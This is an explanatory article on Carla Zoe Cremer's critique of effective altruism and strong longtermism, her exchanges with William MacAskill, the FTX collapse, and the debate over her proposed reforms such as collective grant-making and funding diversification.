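# Carla Zoe Cremer and William MacAskill on governing effective altruism and on longtermism

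## Who Cremer and MacAskill are, and how their exchanges became public

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. In 2021 and 2022 Carla Zoe Cremer, then a doctoral student at the University of Oxford, criticised the movement's methods and a few people's control over its money and ideas. She proposed a list of reforms to William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders. In August 2022 a New Yorker profile of MacAskill brought their exchanges to general readers. Three months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of EA's biggest donors, went bankrupt, and journalists began asking Cremer about her earlier warnings.

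### The movement and its turn to the long term

EA's moral starting point is an argument by the philosopher Peter Singer. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with a life. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) gives the argument's second step, that our everyday position is similar because we know of immense suffering that we could relieve without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. Effective altruists added the question of which of the many ways to help does the most good per dollar or hour.

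*Defective Altruism*, a 2022 article in Current Affairs, cites the Centre for Effective Altruism's claim that tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries were applying the movement's ideas. It puts the money committed to EA causes at $46 billion, most of it apparently pledged by a handful of billionaires. Cremer's complaint about power starts from this concentration of funding.

Early effective altruists worked mainly on poverty in the global South and on animals in factory farms. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) traces a second strand of the movement to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on threats to humanity, and to early research in Berkeley on the long-term impact of artificial intelligence. According to the philosopher Crary (2023), a critic of the movement, as EA's budgets swelled, MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord began to use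 the word "longtermism" for a view that a conspicuous subset of effective altruists championed.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, one that leaves room for others. MacAskill defended it in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argued for strong longtermism, which goes further, in *The case for strong longtermism*, a working paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. *Summary*, Elliott Thornley's digest of that paper for the institute, defines strong longtermism as the view that nothing about what we do now matters more than how it affects the far future. MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) were a little more guarded in their chapter *The moral case for long-term thinking*, where they made the claim only for "many situations".

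The case rests on the premises that the future could be very large and that people today can affect it, either by lowering the chance of premature human extinction or by influencing which lasting state the world settles into. Greaves and MacAskill drew two conclusions from this. Their axiological version of strong longtermism holds that some of our options are better than others chiefly because of their effects on the far future. Their deontic version is about what we should do. A person could accept the first and reject the second, for example by holding that morality does not require people to give up much for strangers who may never exist. MacAskill and colleagues replied that the benefits are large and the personal sacrifices comparatively small, so morality does require the effort. Their examples were reducing the risk of extinction, preventing climate change, guiding the development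 of AI and investing money for later use.

### A founder and a doctoral student

MacAskill, an associate professor of philosophy, was 35 when FTX collapsed. He had co-founded some of EA's earliest organisations, and the movement took its name in 2011, while he was helping to build them. The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism* credits him alone with creating the movement, which overstates his role, since Ord and others were also involved. But few people doubted his standing. The economist Tyler Cowen called him "perhaps the intellectual leader" of EA when introducing him in July 2022 in Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*. His first book on the subject, *Doing Good Better*, came out in 2015, and *What We Owe the Future* followed on 16 August 2022 with a large publicity campaign.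 More recently, in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, Mounk introduced him as a senior research fellow at Forethought Research.

Cremer began as a success story for effective altruism. 1843 Magazine's *The good delusion* (2022) opens with a June 2017 article about her in the German magazine *Stern*, published when she was 22. She had grown up in a left-wing family on a farm near Marburg, where she looked after sick horses, and had sold fair-trade coffee to raise money for charity. *Stern* presented a "new Zoe" who had moved on to more effective ways of helping.

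By 2021 she was a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and an affiliate of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. According to CERN's 2021 biography, *Cremer, Carla Zoe*, she was to start a doctorate in computational neuroscience that autumn on a scholarship from the Oxford institute, and her work lay between AI, neuroscience and the democratic evaluation of extreme risks from technology. Although she later described the existential-risk field very differently, she had praised its openness in an earlier profile, the Future of Life Institute's *Carla Zoe Cremer*, saying that everyone welcomed initiative and nobody would hold you back for trying something new.

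Cremer described her place in the movement differently at different times. In December 2021 she called herself and her co-author early-career researchers "within the community". After FTX's collapse, she wrote in Vox's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) that she had always refused to label herself an effective altruist, though she admitted to a few months' "love affair" with the idea. Both can be true of someone who worked in the movement's institutions without adopting the label. Some effective altruists objected that an outsider's proposals were too vague to fix their problems. Commenting as CarlaZoeC on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Cremer answered that people who claim to analyse risk on behalf of all humanity owe explanations to non-members as well.

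Cremer and MacAskill differed in influence as well as in age and title. Cremer's doctoral funding came from the Future of Humanity Institute, which took money from EA donors, so she was questioning the power of people her own institute relied on. MacAskill could offer critics funding or pass their suggestions to people who had it. Cremer later wrote that it would have been easy for him to make sure something happened, if only because he could delegate more readily than others. In the same comment, she said it would be "ridiculous" to blame him alone and that she wanted a debate about incentives and structures rather than individuals.

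### The organisations

Several organisations come up repeatedly in the dispute, and are described here as they were at the time. The Centre for Effective Altruism coordinated the movement and ran its conferences. The Centre and several sister projects were legally part of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States. MacAskill was a trustee of Effective Ventures, and in mid-2023 he planned to resign once it found new trustees. Open Philanthropy was the movement's largest established grant-maker, funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Forethought Foundation promoted academic research on global risks and priorities, and MacAskill had his own team there.

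The fifth, the FTX Future Fund, made longtermist grants with money from FTX, the exchange Sam Bankman-Fried had founded. MacAskill says he was an unpaid adviser to the fund. Persuasion's *The Problem with Effective Altruism* says he served on its board until 2022, and adds that the fund gave $30 million to a British EA charity whose board he chaired. The difference affects how much responsibility a reader assigns him, because board members, unlike advisers, normally have formal authority over an organisation. On either account, he was advising a funder that supported a charity he helped to govern.

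Both Cremer and MacAskill had met Bankman-Fried long before the fund existed. Táíwò and Stein write in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?* that MacAskill first met him when Bankman-Fried was a third-year student at MIT. MacAskill pitched him "earning to give", the strategy of making as much money as possible to donate it. Cremer met him in 2018, in the last year of her biology degree. By her account in Vox, a senior effective altruist suggested that she trade cryptocurrency for the movement's causes, and she agreed to fly to Oxford for a trial day with Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. She found the explanations haphazard and the people odd, and by midday she had given up on joining.

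### From a Forum post to the New Yorker and after

In December 2020 Cremer saw an early draft of a paper by Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Cambridge centre, and Émile Torres, a writer who had become one of longtermism's fiercest critics. She recalls on the Forum that she found the arguments promising but wanted a different tone and content. She thought Torres was by then ready to "inoculate" people against EA, while she wanted to start a discussion inside it. She and Torres parted ways, and she and Kemp wrote what she calls an entirely different paper, which started the public argument.

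The paper they published in December 2021 criticised the study of existential risk for lacking a rigorous and safe method. Cremer announced it on the Forum in *Democratising Risk* (2021), a post that dealt less with the paper's arguments than with how people had received them. The paper was in its 28th version and had gone through more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom the authors had picked because they expected them to disagree. She wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop publication because they feared that EA funders would take offence and withdraw support. She conceded that the authors did not know whether those fears had any basis. The pressure she described came from people guessing at what funders would do, so it is not evidence that any funder threatened anyone.

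Funders replied in the comments. One commenter wrote that whoever had predicted such a reaction "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". MacAskill, who was on holiday and had only skimmed the paper, said it pained him that people had discouraged Cremer from publishing. He invited anyone who wanted money for in-depth critical work on EA or longtermism to email him, and promised to try to consider suggestions by the end of January. Other readers were less welcoming, including one who thought the paper poorly argued and asked whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined".

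Cremer took up the offer by drawing up a short list of proposals, *EA Structural Reforms*, and circulating it among the funders who had said they wanted to support criticism. The draft contains almost no supporting argument. She explained at the top that she would write out her reasons only if she received "a clear signal that this is worth my time". In February 2022 she spent an hour in MacAskill's office arguing for such measures, and afterwards sent him and his team another email.

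The Forum post and MacAskill's reply are public, so anyone can compare their wording. The only known account of the meeting is Cremer's, and she published it after FTX had failed, when the question of who had ignored good advice had become painful. That account calls for some caution, as do her reports of what reviewers said in private, though this doesn't make her unreliable. Her draft list survives and shows what she was proposing, but not how MacAskill answered.

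In May 2022 Cremer sharpened her language, saying on a podcast that EA had "a great hunger for and blindness to power". In August the New Yorker published a long profile of MacAskill by Gideon Lewis-Kraus, which described the exchanges between the two. Crary treats the profile as part of the publicity for *What We Owe the Future*. If that is right, the book's publicity campaign brought Cremer's criticism to its widest audience up to then. She later listed that campaign among the risky undertakings that a few people had decided on in the movement's name.

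MacAskill welcomed the profile in a public thread on 8 August 2022, and effective altruists on the Forum mostly liked it too. In their discussion, which shared the profile's title, *The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism*, one reader judged it neither hagiography nor "a motivated hit piece", and others admired its thoroughness. They also discussed personal sacrifice, media strategy and outside readers' hostility to longtermism, but nobody mentioned Cremer or her proposals.

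FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Bankman-Fried, whose fortune had peaked at $26.5 billion, had taken much of the cash customers had entrusted to the exchange. He was found guilty of fraud and money laundering a year later, as McBain (2023) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion*, and was sentenced to 25 years in prison, according to the philosopher Leif Wenar (2024). The collapse immediately affected EA because many organisations had planned around grants from the Future Fund. People joked online that Cremer's warnings had "aged like fine wine". She agreed with more critical readers that the warnings had not been specific enough to count as prophecy.

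On 30 January 2023 Cremer set out her side at length in the Vox article, including the February meeting. Vox disclosed with the article that Bankman-Fried's family foundation had awarded its Future Perfect section a grant the previous August. In June 2023 MacAskill published a long Forum post on how centralised EA was and ought to be.

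## The dispute over strong longtermism and the study of existential risk

Before Cremer drew up her reforms, she and Kemp criticised the reasoning that leads some effective altruists to put the far future first. MacAskill had co-written a leading defence of that reasoning. Both sides think human extinction is worth studying and preventing, but they disagree about how far to trust calculations about the far future and whose values should go into them.

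### How the case for strong longtermism works

Besides a large future that people today can affect, the case requires that future people count. MacAskill puts this premise first in a summary quoted in *The New Moral Mathematics*, a review of *What We Owe the Future*. A hiker who leaves broken glass on a path does wrong if a child later steps on it, whether that happens next week or in a century. These premises support caring about the long run, but they aren't enough to rank it above everything else. Strong longtermism holds that far-future effects matter most in our most important decisions. To reach this conclusion, its defenders usually compare options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

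Here is an invented example. A donor has a million dollars. A health charity can save one life for every $5,000, so the money would save 200 people. Alternatively, the donor could pay for work that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. If 10¹⁴ people (a hundred trillion) will live provided humanity survives, the expected number of lives saved is

10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁹ = 100,000,

which is 500 times what the health charity can do. Now suppose the true reduction is a thousand times smaller, one in a trillion. The expected figure falls to 100, and the health charity wins. The break-even point is a reduction of two in a trillion. Nobody can measure changes in extinction risk that finely, so the ranking depends on a guess.

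Larger populations make the ranking harder to overturn. Bostrom assigned a 1% chance to a future with 10⁵⁴ people and concluded that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point was worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (The figures, as Cremer and Kemp quote them in *Democratising Risk*, multiply out to far more, about 10³² lives.) With numbers like these, the far future would still rank higher even if a donor overrated a grant's effect a trillionfold.

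Cremer and Kemp accepted expected value as a useful theoretical tool, but objected to relying on it where probabilities are both tiny and poorly known, because writing a guess as a number makes it look more scientific. One of their examples was Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century. The press repeated it widely, though it is unclear how anyone could check it. They also raised Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for your wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but the promised benefit is so large that anyone who simply maximises expected value should hand over the wallet.

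Researchers in the field usually answered that the big risks, especially advanced AI, are far more probable than that. Cremer and Kemp replied that this doesn't settle what to do about other speculative dangers, and suggested a threshold of plausibility below which the field would not spend its resources. Such a threshold would rule out the mugger's claim, but it wouldn't help the donor in the invented example, because extinction can be quite likely even when one grant has a minute effect on it.

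In her 2023 article for Vox, Cremer added an objection about learning from mistakes. She pointed out that someone who is wrong about how a project affects people 300 years from now will never find out, and neither will the donors. She thought this gave effective altruists room to keep changing what counted as doing good, though she did not blame longtermism for their misjudgement of FTX. Kelsey Piper asked a related question in her review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* for Asterisk. His examples of lasting influence include the abolitionists and the spread of Confucianism. Piper wanted to know what share of the people who tried to shape the distant future had succeeded, which can't be worked out from successes alone. Cremer's objection has less force against work with nearer results, because researchers can test whether a vaccine protects people now even if they can't observe its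 effects in the 24th century.

### Whose values define an existential risk

Cremer and Kemp thought these calculations belonged to a wider outlook, which they named the techno-utopian approach. In *Democratising Risk*, they describe it as a combination of strong longtermism, transhumanism and total utilitarianism. Transhumanism is the view that it would be valuable to explore ways of living beyond the present human form, such as enhanced bodies or digital minds. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the total well-being in them, no matter who enjoys it or when. Someone who holds all three views will think that the best future contains enormous numbers of very happy posthuman beings, and that losing that future would be the greatest catastrophe.

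Cremer and Kemp called the approach an "ideal type", meaning that individual authors might accept only parts of it. They used citation counts to show its influence. By May 2021, two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations combined, against 24 for one of the few papers with an alternative framework. These counts are weak evidence of agreement, since people also cite work they reject, and Bostrom's papers had been out for longer. Cremer and Kemp also listed *What We Owe the Future* among books with a techno-utopian character, eight months before it was published.

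Cremer and Kemp's main example was Bostrom's definition of existential risk. It covers extinction and any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", the level of development that allows the highest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. By this definition a nuclear war that kills everyone is an existential catastrophe, and so is a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp expected most people to find it odd to group the two together.

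Cremer and Kemp's evidence that few people share the underlying values is patchy. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories to which total utilitarianism belongs. A 2007 survey of a transhumanist association drew 760 responses, 90% of them from men. Cremer and Kemp acknowledged that neither survey measured what the general public thinks. They also granted that an unpopular view can be correct, but argued that a field whose advice reaches governments shouldn't rely on one uncommon view while the moral questions are still open.

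Ord had tried to define existential risk without assuming particular values. He defined it as a risk that threatens humanity's long-term potential, and proposed that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp answered that you can't identify threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what it is. For instance, Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and they asked why someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality should agree. They preferred Bostrom's version in one respect, because he stated his values openly and readers could reject them.

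The example did not serve their purpose well. A commenter on the Forum post, also called *Democratising Risk*, replied that a future without industry could mean losing 48.6% of infants and children. Most people want children to survive, so a person can dread that future without being a transhumanist.

Cremer and Kemp accepted that almost everyone would want to avoid some outcomes, such as extinction or a nuclear winter. They therefore proposed dividing the field, so that scientists would study what causes global catastrophes and what could cause extinction, separately from questions about how bad extinction would be and which forms of society are good. People with very different values could then use the same findings about pandemics, although they would still have to argue about which risks to reduce first.

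### How studying the risk could increase it

Cremer and Kemp thought that looking at hazards one at a time was part of the danger. Disaster researchers also study how exposed and vulnerable people are, and how responses to a threat can cause harm. *Democratising Risk* gives the example of spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. The spraying may pose no direct threat of global catastrophe, but if a war or a volcanic eruption stopped it for long enough, the suppressed warming would arrive quickly. In *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schliesser similarly objected that MacAskill's book treats a number of existential risks as uncorrelated.

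Cremer and Kemp also asked why so few people in the field wanted to stop dangerous technologies. In the estimates they cite, natural extinction risk is at most about 0.05% per century, while several scholars put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at one in six or higher. New technologies account for most of the difference. The field usually recommended "differential technological development", which means trying to get protective technologies before risky ones. Cremer and Kemp doubted that anyone could tell years ahead which inventions would be safer, or that such fine control would be easier than a ban.

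They had some historical evidence, since a 1976 convention against the hostile use of weather modification seems to have curtailed research into it. But one treaty is weak evidence about AI, which companies and states have much stronger reasons to build. The techno-utopian approach also has a difficulty here. Under Bostrom's definition, a permanent halt to technological progress would itself be an existential catastrophe, so anyone who accepts the definition has to continue that progress, whatever the danger.

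Cremer and Kemp also feared what governments might do in the name of survival. They noted that the United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the threat of sudden nuclear war had been used to justify letting the president alone order a nuclear strike. They cited a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency provisions had more deaths, even after the researchers controlled for the severity of the disaster. Such a study can't rule out that failing governments, which might have had more deaths anyway, are more likely to use emergency powers.

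The threat of human extinction could justify almost anything. In his "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom considered what it would take to protect civilisation if some future invention let small groups destroy it. His scenario included worldwide surveillance, with everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Cremer and Kemp knew that some readers took this as a thought experiment, but pointed out that Bostrom published it in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and promoted it in a TED talk. They worried that an aspiring autocrat could use the argument, though they did not accuse longtermists of wanting tyranny.

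However, a longtermist can reject Bostrom's conclusion. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, a reply to similar criticism, argues that most of the danger comes from state militaries and large companies, so surveillance of private individuals would focus on the wrong people. Cremer and Kemp also wrote that those who create the worst hazards often control the surveillance. The two sides are close on this point, but they still disagree about whether Bostrom's proposal was one scholar's mistake or a natural result of giving the far future so much weight.

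### The case for wider participation

Cremer and Kemp wanted the people who would bear these risks to help decide which ones to take. In *Democratising Risk*, they understood democracy as decision-making by many people who think differently, have equal power, and both deliberate and vote. For existential risk, this would mean recruiting researchers with other values and backgrounds, surveying the public, and putting policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

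They thought this was fair, since the future of humanity is everyone's business, and they also expected it to lead to better decisions. They relied on work by Hong and Page, who found that a diverse group of problem-solvers could be more accurate than a less diverse one, even when its members were individually less accurate. This supports consulting widely on factual questions, such as how a pandemic might disrupt food supplies. It is less useful for choosing between visions of the future, because there is no agreed right answer.

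The other expected benefit was restraint, because Cremer and Kemp thought ordinary citizens would never sacrifice a billion living people for a minute improvement in the odds of an intergalactic civilisation, which the techno-utopian approach could recommend. Voters have good reason to avoid catastrophes that might kill them, but strong longtermists worry mostly about people who can't vote because they don't exist yet. One critic on the Forum complained that the paper didn't discuss how to include future generations in democratic decisions. That is a serious omission, but it doesn't follow that a few philosophers and donors would represent those generations any better.

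In 2024 Cremer and Kemp republished *Democratising Risk* almost word for word as a book chapter. They replaced its abstract with a list of highlights, which sharpened the political charge that the approach suited elites who were themselves adding to existential risk. They also said more directly that "existential ethics", their name for the study of which societies are good, should cover how to organise societies in the present. *What We Owe the Future* had been out for well over a year by then. They kept it on their list of techno-utopian books but did not discuss its arguments.

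### The exchange on the Forum

In the December 2021 post *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote, "We do not hate longtermism, utilitarianism or transhumanism", and said that she and Kemp agreed with some facets of each. She was less conciliatory about how people had received the paper. By her account, the reviewers who reacted worst were those who identified most strongly with EA. Some of them told her that the community already welcomed criticism, and that the techno-utopian approach did not exist or did not dominate the field. She wrote that these same people tried to prevent publication.

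Along with his apology, MacAskill offered funding for "red team" work, meaning deliberate attempts to find faults in EA, longtermism and strong longtermism, or in the practical conclusions people drew from them. He had only skimmed the paper and did not address its arguments in his reply, so the reply is not evidence that he accepted or rejected any of them.

Another funder, whom other commenters called Nick, wrote that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions in any grant he decided. The head of EA Funds, which also makes grants in the movement, was interested in paying for critiques of popular EA ideas. These assurances addressed the fear that had led people to discourage publication, but they came only after Cremer and Kemp had taken the risk.

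The most detailed objection in the thread was that Cremer and Kemp had several times asserted their case, with a citation or two, instead of arguing for it. The commenter was particularly annoyed by the passage in which they preferred bans to differential technological development, and asked how more than 20 reviewers could have failed to supply the opposing arguments. Another reader replied that Cremer and Kemp had not set out to refute the techno-utopian approach, only to show how values enter the analysis of risk. That is a reasonable defence of their pages on definitions, but it doesn't excuse the passage on bans, where they compared two policies and gave the case for only one.

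The same critic also wrote that funders had a responsibility to reduce the reach of wrong arguments that would cause harm if believed. Several readers disagreed, and one said that if this view were common in the movement, it would support Cremer's claims. The critic then explained that this meant declining to fund bad work, not censoring it, and that the remark was not about Cremer and Kemp's paper. Even under this milder version, funders would have to judge which criticisms of their own beliefs are bad.

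### What MacAskill's own work answers

Cremer's account of the February 2022 meeting is about decision-making power, so MacAskill's views on longtermism have to be taken from his published work. According to Steele (2022), in *'Longtermism'*, he coined the word in 2017. In an April 2022 thread announcing *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill (2022) presented a modest form of longtermism, in which the long run is one key priority. This is much weaker than the claim he had defended with Greaves, that we can often ignore shorter-run effects when deciding what to do. Someone who holds the book's view could still give the hypothetical million dollars to the health charity.

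In The Atlantic's *Effective altruism's philosopher king just wants to be practical* (2022), MacAskill also complained that people seem to think a view is unjustified unless you act on the most extreme version of it. His refusal to follow the calculation all the way partly answers Cremer and Kemp's fear that longtermists would sacrifice living people for a tiny chance of a vast future, but it leaves open where to stop.

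In his August 2022 essay *The Case for Longtermism*, MacAskill argued that the interests of present and future people seldom conflict, because there is "remarkable overlap" between what is best for people now and what is best for their descendants. Air pollution from fossil fuels kills millions of people prematurely every year, so moving to clean energy helps both. He thought the same of preventing pandemics, controlling AI and reducing the danger of nuclear war. If he is right, this work can be justified without counting Bostrom's 10⁵⁴ future people, but longtermism also changes fewer decisions than its supporters suggest. Cremer and Kemp's objection was about the cases where present and future interests do conflict.

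Defenders of longtermism also deny that it depends on total utilitarianism. According to *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill began with variations on that theory and then went beyond it. Cremer and Kemp had already called the non-utilitarian case for strong longtermism weak "for now". They agreed that many moral theories give reasons to prevent extinction, but denied that those theories also support the claim that most value lies in the far future. The more modest thesis of MacAskill's book does not need that claim, so their objection does not apply to it.

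The book is closer to Cremer's views on political power than her list of techno-utopian works would suggest. As Schliesser reports in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2* (2022), MacAskill worries about a world in which everyone comes to hold the same moral views. He is rather critical of world government because he values political and social experiments, which sets his position apart from the global controls in Bostrom's scenario. In a passage that Schliesser quotes in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may set at some point. Cremer would ask who gets to shape it, since someone can want a variety of moral views to survive without giving the people who hold them a vote.

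MacAskill stayed closer to the approach Cremer and Kemp criticised when he treated technological stagnation as a serious danger. The Forum user elifland (2022), in *My take on What We Owe the Future*, thought he overrated this danger and underrated the risk of AI systems taking over. Asterisk's *What We Owe The Future* describes similar complaints from effective altruists who shared MacAskill's outlook but found his priorities out of line with what most longtermists were doing. Cremer and Kemp had criticised a whole field and its funders, so MacAskill's more moderate book does not show that the field's grants had also become more moderate.

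## The reforms Cremer proposed, and whether they would have worked

The draft of *EA Structural Reforms* that Cremer sent to funders is undated, but it links to her December 2021 post, so it must be later. She wanted EA institutions to have good long-term effects, arrive at correct policies and stay pleasant for most of their members. She sorted her proposals into lists by how sure she was of them. She wanted the movement to hire someone full time to develop different ways of implementing the ideas on list A and then carry one out. The ideas on list B needed research and discussion first.

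### What was on the lists

The first proposal in List A is to protect whistleblowers by giving legal, financial and social support to members of EA organisations who reveal something in the public interest. Cremer also wanted every institution to name its funders on its website, and grant-makers to report their conflicts of interest in detail. Those reports could have covered MacAskill's overlapping roles at the FTX Future Fund and a charity it supported.

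In *If EA Community-Building Could Be Net-Negative, What Follows?*, posted on 2 January, the Forum user joshcmorrison (2023) thought whistleblower protection was obviously worth having. Jan Kulveit, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Cremer, was doubtful. He said in the comments that a formal scheme might suit an organisation of 400 people but not a team of four, and that a scheme that only seems to work can be worse than none. Cremer replied that she had never said every organisation needed its own. One scheme for the whole movement would meet much of Kulveit's objection. It could also fill a gap in the law if another commenter was right that American protections often cover only what employers do to their current staff. Such protections would not help a whistleblower whose next grant application failed because the funder held a grudge.

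The next proposal was much more demanding. Each EA institution would halve its reliance on EA funders within five years, so that it would have to convince outsiders that its work was good and relevant. An organisation that got its whole $2 million budget from EA donors would have to find $1 million a year elsewhere to stay the same size.

A single organisation might manage that, but it is hard to see how the whole movement could. An estimate posted on the Forum in December 2024 put EA funding in 2023 at about $780 million, leaving out the charity evaluator GiveWell. Open Philanthropy supplied $691 million of this, or 89%. On those figures, halving everyone's reliance without cutting any work would mean raising roughly $390 million a year from outsiders, few of whom want to pay for research on shrimp welfare. (One commenter thought the estimate exaggerated the concentration, because plenty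 of donors outside the movement already fund some of the same causes.)

*Funding Diversification is a Tradeoff* explains that in any group of funders, one will be willing to give more than the rest, so an organisation that expands as far as its money allows ends up depending on that funder. It can avoid this only by staying smaller, at least for a while. Lukas Gloor, another commenter in joshcmorrison's thread, noticed that Cremer had said very little about such drawbacks.

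Cremer's "online forum of concerns" would have been cheap by comparison. Once a year, all effective altruists could raise worries about the movement's central organisations and vote for the most pressing. A central organisation would promise beforehand to address a fixed number of the top entries. The EA Forum already let people post complaints and vote on them, so only the promise was new. But Cremer didn't say what would count as addressing a worry, so an organisation could have kept its promise just by writing a short, polite reply.

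The rest of list A dealt mostly with conferences. Cremer wanted debates, including with academics who disagree with EA, instead of friendly on-stage interviews with leaders. She also wanted organisers to explain their decisions about whom to admit or reject, and she wanted more openness about the meetings where leaders coordinated.

List B went further into how institutions run themselves. Directors would no longer make strategic, funding and hiring decisions. EA institutions would give good journalists full access and employ more people from outside the movement. A "counter foundation" with independent staff would investigate EA and other philanthropic institutions, and its minimum budget would be tied to what EA funders spent elsewhere.

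Funding decisions appear on both lists, so it isn't clear how sure Cremer was about them. She may have meant grants to other organisations on list A and an institute's own budget on list B, but she didn't say so.

### How collective grant-making would work

Cremer wanted the movement to switch its funding to collective grant-making within five years, with many people deliberating and voting on grants instead of a few officers deciding them. The switch would start with experiments, and the first step was to choose a "safe" cause area and set aside small pots of money in it. She didn't define "safe", but she presumably meant an area where a bad grant would waste money without doing much other harm. That would include distributing bed nets but not research on dangerous viruses.

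Each pot would have a different decision-making method, so that people could compare the methods. Every method would include experts on the subject and give their views suitable weight. The participants would first collect the arguments for and against each grant and weigh them in public, then vote by simple majority or another rule such as quadratic voting. In quadratic voting, each person gets a budget of credits, and casting *n* votes for one option uses *n*² credits. One vote uses 1 credit and three votes use 9, so people can show that they care strongly about a grant, but each extra vote uses more credits than the last.

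Meanwhile, one existing funding committee would keep making decisions, but they would have to pass an evaluation by a random sample of effective altruists. If the experiments went well, the number of participants would depend on the decision. Some decisions might go to experts and a random sample of members, and others might be open to any effective altruist or even to people outside the movement.

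Cremer based her confidence in this on research about group decisions. When critics on the Forum dismissed decentralised decision-making, she told them to start with the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Hong and Page, whose work she and Kemp had already used. In Hong and Page's mathematical model, the best individual problem-solvers tend to think alike and get stuck at the same points, while the members of a randomly chosen group get stuck at different points and so can help one another along. Landemore argued on similar grounds that many ordinary people who deliberate and vote can decide better than a few experts.

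An invented example with averages shows the idea more simply. Suppose a grant will in fact help 100 people. Two experts with the same training guess 120 and 124, so their average is 22 too high. Two other people, with different backgrounds, guess 70 and 134. Each of them is further out than either expert, but one guesses too low and the other too high, and their average of 102 is nearly right. For any set of guesses,

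(error of the average)² = average of (individual error)² − average of (distance from the group's average)².

For the experts, this gives 488 − 4 = 484, which is 22². The other pair's disagreement helps because it makes their errors mostly cancel, giving 1,028 − 1,024 = 4, which is 2².

However, averaging cannot remove a mistake that everyone makes. A random sample of effective altruists would share many assumptions, including trust in particular donors and leaders, so Cremer's plan needed the outsiders and subject experts. Hong and Page's model also assumes that the solvers are reasonably able and that there is an agreed right answer. It is therefore more useful for choosing between two malaria charities than for choosing between a malaria charity and AI research.

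The main objection on the Forum was that existing grant-makers were better at the job. In *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, posted on 18 January, Whitaker (2023) considered this obviously true of Holden Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, who led Open Philanthropy. They had spent years on the questions, and he would trust them over almost any other effective altruist, let alone a group chosen by lottery. He didn't cite any record of how their grants had turned out. Cremer had no results from collective grant-making in EA either, and the small pots of money she proposed were meant to produce some. A trial with grants for bed nets could have produced them within a few years, but a trial with longtermist grants could only have compared how carefully each group reasoned.

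### Whose money it is

Even if a large group would choose better grants, the donors would have to agree to fund them. Most of the money belonged to Moskovitz and Tuna, and Whitaker asked what reformers would do if the couple refused. EA organisations could jointly turn down Open Philanthropy's grants until it gave in, but tens or perhaps hundreds of people would have to risk their livelihoods, and new donors would hardly want to join a movement that had threatened its existing ones.

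Whitaker was also answering a more ambitious demand than Cremer's. That month an anonymous group had published *Doing EA Better*, a very long critique that repeated her five-year goal for collective funding and added that donors should commit a large part of their wealth to EA bodies or to trusts those bodies controlled. In *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, Whitaker agreed that more openness and community input would be perfectly reasonable at EA Funds, because that programme belonged to one of the movement's own institutions.

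Moskovitz wrote in the discussion that he had seriously considered Cremer's proposal but could not work out who would get to vote. He had consulted Justin Rosenstein, who co-founded the software company Asana with him and whose later organisation favours choosing decision-makers by lot. Rosenstein thought an electorate could be defined well only by where people live or by including the whole world. If membership were open, people could join just to capture the money, and Moskovitz did not think a membership fee would stop them. He mentioned a 2015 takeover attempt that nearly succeeded at the Sierra Club, an American environmental group.

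*Doing EA Better* replied that an infiltrator would have to spend years in the movement for a small chance of being drawn in a lottery. This is a good answer for a panel chosen by lot from committed members, but less so for an open vote. Moskovitz then asked why a proposal to start small needed his blessing. Cremer's first step needed only a small pot of money and a willing funder, but people living on grants and savings were not well placed to provide the money themselves.

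Berger thought that the arguments for democracy, if taken seriously, would give control to far more people than the members of a self-selected movement. He was more persuaded by the case for more decision-makers within EA, but thought this might look more like regranting, in which many individuals each get a budget to give away.

Some effective altruists didn't accept that the money belonged entirely to the donors. One commenter on *The EA community does not own its donors' money* pointed out that big donors are the lucky few among those who tried to get rich for the cause. The commenter guessed that a 70/30 split between donors and workers would be fairer than one that favoured donors even more, but thought it still gave the workers too little. This argument concerns what donors morally owe and gives nobody a legal claim. Táíwò and Stein complain more broadly that EA was supposed to discipline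 philanthropists but gave them new tools for pursuing their own preoccupations.

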